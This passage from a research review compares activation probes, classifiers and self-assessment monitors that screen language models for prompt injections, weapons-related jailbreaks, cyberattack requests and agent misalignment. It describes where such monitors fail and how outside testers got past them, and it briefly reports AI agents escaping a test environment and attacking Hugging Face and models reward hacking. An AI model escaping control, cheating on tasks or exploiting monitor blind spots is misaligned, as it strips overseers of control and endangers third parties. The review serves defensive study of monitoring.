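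The probes also flagged 40–80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process. These errors don't depend on odd wording, whereas the substitutions could sound odd, and a request that nearly reads "make a bomb" might still resemble one to the model.

When asked whether a prompt was harmful, the three models were 96.5–100% accurate on two harmful and two harmless datasets, much better than the probes. The models could evidently distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, but the probes hadn't learned to use that distinction.

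A sparse probe would probably have learned the same styles, since selection methods tend to keep whatever predicts the label in training.

### Adding harmless twins

A developer can instead change the data so that the style no longer predicts the label. Kale and Vishwanath did this for prompt injections, using AgentDojo, a simulation in which an AI agent handles banking, office work, Slack messages and travel bookings. A monitor reads the agent's activations before each action and should flag the agent when it has just read an injection.

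In the standard data, the harmless examples are other moments from the same attacked conversations, so they differ from the attacks in when they occur and how much text the agent has just read. The classifier that used only these clues, as four numbers about position and three about text lengths, reached an AUROC of 0.91–0.98. With the position numbers alone, it reached 0.80–0.86.

Leaving out whole applications didn't expose this, because all four contain the same clues. Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing has the same limitation when the datasets were built with the same method.

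Earlier work found a similar problem in an agent that processes images. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026), an injection probe separates real injections from clean steps almost perfectly, but has an AUROC of 0.489 against scrambled versions, which is no better than guessing.

Kale and Vishwanath added two kinds of harmless example to the training data. A *clean twin* is the same moment in the same task without the injection. A *look-alike* keeps the injection's formatting but replaces its request with a harmless notice, for instance that a meeting has moved to Friday. They also added injections without the formatting, so that formatting alone wouldn't predict the label.

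False alarms on clean twins fell from 41–80% to 4–27% across six models when about 450–580 look-alikes per model were added to a training set of roughly 20,000 examples. The classifier and default threshold stayed the same. This test used familiar applications but different tasks. False alarms on look-alikes fell even more.

Matching each twin exactly to its attack was important. In one comparison, adding clean twins reduced false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, while adding as many clean moments from other positions reduced them only to 45%. Twins prevent the probe from using anything in the surrounding conversation as a clue, even something the developer never thought of. To make a look-alike, the developer must first suspect the formatting. Look-alikes also help less with formats they don't cover. In two other attack formats, the improved probe still flagged 49% of harmless notices, down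 from 92%.

With the new data, the probe did not reliably catch more attacks in new applications. The share of successful attacks (those that had fooled the agent) that it flagged rose from 69% to 82% with a threshold set on the familiar applications, but fell from 82% to 74% with one set on harmless traffic from the new application. At the default threshold, the share of unformatted injections it caught fell from 89% to 58%. False alarms stayed low, so the main benefit that carried over was the reduction in false alarms.

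The same data also helped a filter that read only the text of the latest tool output. In familiar applications, its false alarm rate on look-alikes fell from 81% to 4%. The improvement therefore didn't depend on reading activations, whether few or many.

### Asking the model to classify the prompt

Another option is to make the model's judgement easier to read. Tillman and Mossing had found that adding a question to the text made dense probes transfer better. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested this under LODO with 13 datasets and three open models. They added a short instruction after the user's message and trained a linear probe on the activations at the instruction's last token.

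The researchers compared several instructions to find out which part mattered. One told the model to begin its answer by classifying the input as malicious or benign. Another asked it to choose between the meaningless labels A and B. Others gave an unrelated fact about the ocean or told the model to read the message carefully. The table shows each instruction's average effect on AUROC, in points, across the nine datasets that contain attacks.

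| Instruction | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| Read carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

The meaningless labels worked about as well as the real ones. Being told to classify something seems to change the activations usefully, whatever the classes are. The researchers don't know why. Either the malicious-or-benign instruction or its A/B version helped most where the probe had been weak. On Llama, for example, the real labels raised AUROC on HarmBench from 0.81 to 0.91. Qwen's probe was already good and gained little.

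The real labels matter more at a strict threshold. With a 1% false-positive rate on Llama, the probe caught an average of 31% of attacks without an instruction, 51% with an instruction that used the real labels and 22% with one that used A and B as labels. The two instructions had almost the same AUROC, so comparing only AUROC would have hidden this difference. These figures vary a lot between datasets, and on Qwen both instructions raised the average by only four or five points.

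The benefit extends to probes that read more than one token. David and Fomin tried attention probes and three other ways of combining tokens, and performance improved in 110 of 120 comparisons.

The results on Gemma suggest how this might work. For each source of attacks, the researchers took the direction from the average harmless prompt to the average attack. The average cosine between different sources' directions rose from 0.18 (nearly at right angles) without an instruction to 0.90 (close to 1, which means identical) with a classification instruction. With the instruction, a direction estimated from the other sources separated the left-out source's attacks from harmless prompts with an AUROC of about 0.93, up from 0.74 without it.

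In the terms of the earlier worked cases, the instruction makes the signal compact, but along a direction that can involve every activation. A dense probe can read that direction easily, but a probe limited to a few neurons can do so only if the direction lies close to those neurons' axes. On Llama and Qwen, the directions from different sources already agreed well without an instruction, so this explanation can't account for all of the gain on Llama.

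### Better data or fewer inputs?

Better training data seems the more promising remedy. A sparsity penalty reduces the number of inputs a probe uses, but the probe can still rely on an injection's position in the conversation if position predicts the label. Adding matched examples without the injection makes position less predictive, so training discourages any probe from using it. Matched examples cut false alarms by tens of percentage points, while setting shortcut latents to zero improved performance by 0.7 points at best. These results come from different tests, so the size of the gap doesn't mean much, but it would be surprising if a direct comparison reversed the order.

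Better training data can't prevent every error, because nobody can write a twin for an attack that doesn't exist yet. The twins that Kale and Vishwanath wrote were also more reliable at preventing false alarms than at catching injections in new applications. A sparse probe might still help with the errors that remain after the data improve. To find out, researchers would have to train k-sparse and dense probes on the same matched examples and compare them under LODO, tuning both penalties on left-out datasets.

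## Evidence from monitors in production

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all use activation probes to monitor their models. Their reports mostly cover topics other than how k-sparse probes compare with dense ones, but they show how much of the model each company's probes read and, in Anthropic's case, what happened when the probes read less.

The companies mostly tested their own systems, with test data and grading methods they chose. Fixed test sets can also make a monitor look better than it is, as the gaps under leave-one-dataset-out testing suggest. Attackers who adapt to a monitor are a harder test than any static dataset.

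### Cheap monitors on unseen transformations

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to screen prompts than running a second language model. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, added about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. They trained linear probes on the activations of a model from the Claude 3 Sonnet family, using about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about making biological weapons.

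About 4,000 of the harmful test prompts were dangerous questions rewritten in various ways, such as in another language. Some of these transformations were absent from the training data. The other 2,500 came from people Anthropic had invited to attack other Claude models. These people didn't know about the probes, so the test is little evidence of how well the probes would withstand attacks aimed at them.

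The researchers compared the probes with separate classifiers of different sizes. A probe that took the maximum of a moving average of the token scores did better than a classifier that used 2% as much compute as the guarded model, but worse than one that used 9%. A probe that read the last token of an added question about biological harm did about as well as the moving-average probe. A probe that averaged over all the tokens did worse than the smallest classifier, which used 0.6% as much compute as the guarded model.

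They also retrained only the last layer of the guarded model as a classifier, which worked nearly as well as retraining the whole model. The last-layer classifier's validation loss was much higher than that of fully retrained models with the same test performance, so it did better on new attacks than expected from its results on familiar data. Restricting the classifier may not explain this, because performance showed no clear trend when the researchers retrained 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers instead of one. They attributed the result to the larger model underneath.

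### Reading every layer

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's next system, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and checks both the user's prompts and the model's answers. Its linear probe uses the activations of every layer.

The probe scores each token as the model writes, so it can stop a harmful answer partway through. But each training label applies to a whole exchange. If the same harmless opening appears in both harmful and harmless exchanges, ordinary training pushes the probe to score that opening as 50% likely to be harmful.

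The researchers dealt with this in two steps. They averaged the scores over each run of 16 tokens, then weighted each average's contribution to the training loss by

w_t = exp(z_t) / (sum of exp(z) over all positions)

where z_t is the average ending at token t. Suppose three positions have averages of −2, 0 and 3. Their weights are 0.6%, 4.7% and 94.7%, so training concentrates on the position that looks most harmful and largely ignores the harmless opening. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises a confident false alarm. Leaving out either step let more attacks through.

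They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people whose attacks were not in any classifier's training data. They set every classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. The probe stopped more attacks than a small separate classifier and almost as many as a classifier three times that size, which they had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

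With all the layers, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. Every probe that read fewer layers did worse.

This is the most direct production evidence on whether reading less helps, and it goes against the hypothesis. But it tests only one kind of sparsity, which is reading fewer layers. A single-layer probe still puts dense weights on thousands of activations, and the researchers did not report a probe limited to a few activations spread across all the layers. Sparse probes should in theory do better when there are few training examples, but this training set was large enough that adding more examples didn't improve the probe.

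The probe and the separate classifier also made fairly different mistakes. Averaging their scores stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than averaging the scores of two separate classifiers. A monitor can therefore be useful in combination with others even when it isn't the best one available, and a sparse probe might be useful alongside a dense probe if their mistakes differed enough.

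### What a dense probe costs

If dense probes were expensive, a developer might accept a sparse probe that caught slightly fewer attacks. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate the cost using Gemma 3 27B, which they take to have 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. A linear probe needs one multiplication and one addition for each activation:

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many as the probe. If both assumed dimensions were doubled, the classifier would still need about 5,000 times as many.

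At the same two operations per parameter, the 27-billion-parameter model itself uses about 54 billion operations per token. Reading one layer instead of 46 would save less than 0.001% of that.

A sparse probe on SAE latents can take more computation than a dense one. Computing all 131,072 latents of an SAE with 4,096 inputs takes about 1.1 billion operations per token, nearly 3,000 times as many as the all-layer probe. A developer who needs only 16 latents can compute just those with about 131,000 operations per token, but only if the SAE doesn't compare latents with each other to determine which are active.

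Most of the computation happens after the probe flags an exchange. In Anthropic's production system, the probe checks every exchange, and a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 checks those that score above a threshold. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

An earlier version used a small language model for the first check. This model needed about a third as much compute as the second classifier and passed it about 10% of traffic, so the system used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much compute as running the second classifier on everything. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic, which reduces the figure to about 0.055. This is the eightfold saving that Anthropic reports. A sparser probe could increase the saving only by passing on fewer exchanges.

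### How much did outsiders check?

Anthropic offered people up to $35,000 to get around its monitors. It counted a vulnerability as high-risk if one attack got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. The table compares four systems, with costs relative to the first.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Cost | Live traffic refused |
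|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two language-model classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The evidence that the probe-based system saves compute is much stronger than the evidence that it is more robust. It had the fewest vulnerabilities per attempt, but also the fewest attempts. If it were as vulnerable as the two classifiers in sequence, testers would find an average of 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about half the time. Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards between rounds and used the systems to protect different models.

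Outsiders made the attacks, but Anthropic paid them, and language models graded the results. The UK and US governments' AI testing bodies and the research group FAR.AI also attacked versions of the system. The paper acknowledges their work but does not report their results separately. Bounties can also miss attacks. Experts outside the programme found attacks that worked on all the questions against the two classifiers in sequence, though this took a lot of effort and automated tools.

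The refusal rates should also be compared carefully. Anthropic compares the 0.05% rate of its system with a probe to the 0.38% that an earlier paper reported for separate input and output classifiers. But Anthropic's later version of that design had a rate of only 0.073%, and the other two systems without a probe had lower rates than the system with one.

### One layer of Gemini

Google DeepMind's probes look for requests for help with cyberattacks. As *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of January 2026* points out, they read only one middle layer and only the user's input. Kramár and colleagues list the lack of a comparison with all-layer probes as a limitation. The two companies' results can't show how many layers a monitor should read, because the tasks differ too much.

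The Gemini team worked mostly on how a probe combines tokens. One of its new designs, MultiMax, has several sets of weights, called heads, and sums the highest score each head gives to any token. The team selected a design that takes attention-weighted averages over ten-token windows and keeps the highest one.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
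|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 5.35% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% | 20.9% | 38.14% |
| Ten-token windows (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 2.04% |

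The weighted error covers nine test sets and gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic.

MultiMax is sparse across tokens because each head's output depends on a single token. It detected short attacks in long prompts well, but it also raised many false alarms. The long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens, and all but one of the probes in the table were trained only on much shorter prompts. A maximum score that is rare in a short prompt may be common in such a long one. Windows of ten tokens gave a better balance between detecting attacks and avoiding false alarms.

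The moving-average probe that did well in Anthropic's 2025 study did badly here. It flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, compared with 11% for the selected probe. Each design apparently handles only some changes in the data well, and Kramár and colleagues likewise conclude that no method was best across all the test sets.

Training probes on long prompts worked about as well as using the best new designs, but it made training 22 times as expensive, because activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the processors' memory. Reading every layer would require even more memory. So reading more activations can make a probe more expensive to train, even though it adds little to the cost of running it.

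The team trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. On average, this version's test error was 0.8 percentage points lower than the median version's, a much smaller improvement than the one from choosing a better design. The version that did best on the test data was often much better than the one they kept, so even a fairly varied validation set was a poor guide to performance on new data.

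In the paper's results, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro performed slightly better than one of the probes, although the differences are small compared with the error bars. The paper states at one point that this probe outperforms every language model tested, but the results don't show this. Having Flash decide the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain gave a lower error than either alone.

Google DeepMind says this work informed the probes it now runs in Gemini. The error rates come from test sets that its own researchers and colleagues put together, including real traffic with personal details removed.

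### OpenAI's random sample

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes monitoring for a different purpose, to catch the company's own AI agents deceiving people or acting without permission. OpenAI expanded this monitoring after its agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

Activation probes are the first of OpenAI's four layers of review, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*. OpenAI tunes the probes to catch as much as possible and accepts the false alarms that result. A language model reviews what they flag, and then AI investigators take over. OpenAI is still testing whether the probes catch kinds of misbehaviour that it doesn't know about, so it also sends that model a random 5% of the traffic that the probes did not flag.

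This sample lets OpenAI measure what the probes miss in real use. If the reviewer finds three real problems in the sample, the probes have probably missed about 60 in total. The sample is less useful for stopping a particular incident, because any given missed action has only a 5% chance of being included. If an incident involves 14 actions and each has an independent 5% chance, the sample includes at least one of them about half the time.

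Anthropic's probe sends 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and sending 5% of the remaining traffic as well would nearly double that classifier's work. But to find out whether a sparse or a dense probe misses more new attacks, a developer could run both and send the second classifier a random sample of what each one let through. This would compare the probes on real traffic instead of a researcher's guess about future attacks, though it would miss any attack the second classifier also failed to recognise.

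When OpenAI replayed the July incident through its current monitors, they raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the real breach of Hugging Face. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation of this result. In September, the monitors took 15 minutes to catch a model that had reached the internet during a training run.

These results may be weak evidence about probes. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI sends reinforcement-learning runs of its most advanced models, and internal traffic from its coding agent Codex, directly to the language-model reviewer without using probes first. If OpenAI was already doing this in September, the reviewer caught the escape without help from probes.

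### SAE features in commercial use

The main production case for SAE features comes from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. In 2025 it reported on a project with the Japanese company Rakuten to detect personal data. They trained the detector on synthetic text and used it on real text, so the features had to work on data from a new source.

That is a real change in the data, and a common one, since companies often can't train on their customers' private messages. But nobody was trying to get past this classifier, because people who type their phone number into a chat aren't trying to hide it. Personal data may suit SAEs unusually well, because names, addresses and phone numbers are narrow concepts that could have their own latents, whereas harmful intent may be a broader concept. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in showing that interpretability methods work.

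The same interest applies to Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), which announces probes for reward hacking, where a model earns a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The company says it found a clear internal signal and that its probes can detect the behaviour in real time. Like OpenAI's monitors, the probes target the model's own misbehaviour, not attacks by users.

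### When a flag should count as an alarm

In Anthropic's production system, the probe flags 5.5% of exchanges for further checking, and the whole system refuses 0.05%, so about 109 of every 110 flags do not lead to a refusal. The probe is therefore adequate as a first check, but not for blocking users on its own.

Ordinary AUROC gives little weight to the low false-positive rates that matter here, because rates between 0.1% and 1% make up only 0.9% of the range it averages over. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore used a version that covers rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale, which gives half the weight to rates below 1%. They preferred this to measuring detection at one fixed rate, which they found too noisy. A comparison between sparse and dense probes would be more useful to developers if it used a measure like this.

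The same threshold can also produce a different refusal rate when the traffic changes. Anthropic set the first two systems in its comparison to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but they refused 0.073% and 0.038% of live traffic. A developer willing to refuse 0.1% of live traffic could have lowered the thresholds and caught more attacks.

### Keeping a monitor up to date

A probe's weights are specific to one model, because a new model can represent the same concept along a different direction, which the old weights would not detect. Anthropic tested its probe design on Claude Sonnet 4, but the production probe reads activations from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model it protects.

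Smaller updates may do less damage. In the cipher experiment by He and colleagues, a dense probe still had an AUROC of about 0.99 after the model it read was fine-tuned. But the fine-tuning was narrow, and the researchers didn't test how well the probe's threshold still worked.

Sparse probes probably need more upkeep than dense ones when the monitored model is updated. A probe on SAE latents may need a new SAE as well as new weights, and anyone who had checked by hand what the old latents respond to would have to check the new ones. A probe on a few neurons doesn't need an SAE, but it depends heavily on those neurons continuing to respond to the same things. A dense probe can still use its other inputs if a few change, although an update could also change many at once.

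Anthropic's newest monitor avoids this problem because it doesn't use a probe. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, add a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, asking the model to judge whether the conversation was safe. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. At a 1% false-positive rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of those it labelled high priority.

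Since the model makes the judgement itself, a better model should make better judgements without anyone refitting a probe. Anthropic says that since it began using the method in June, the method has revealed large-scale misuse that its other monitors had missed. But the percentages measure agreement with another Anthropic classifier, so they don't count attacks that both missed. An attack that misleads the model while it answers might also mislead it when it looks back, which is a reason to keep a separately trained probe alongside this method.
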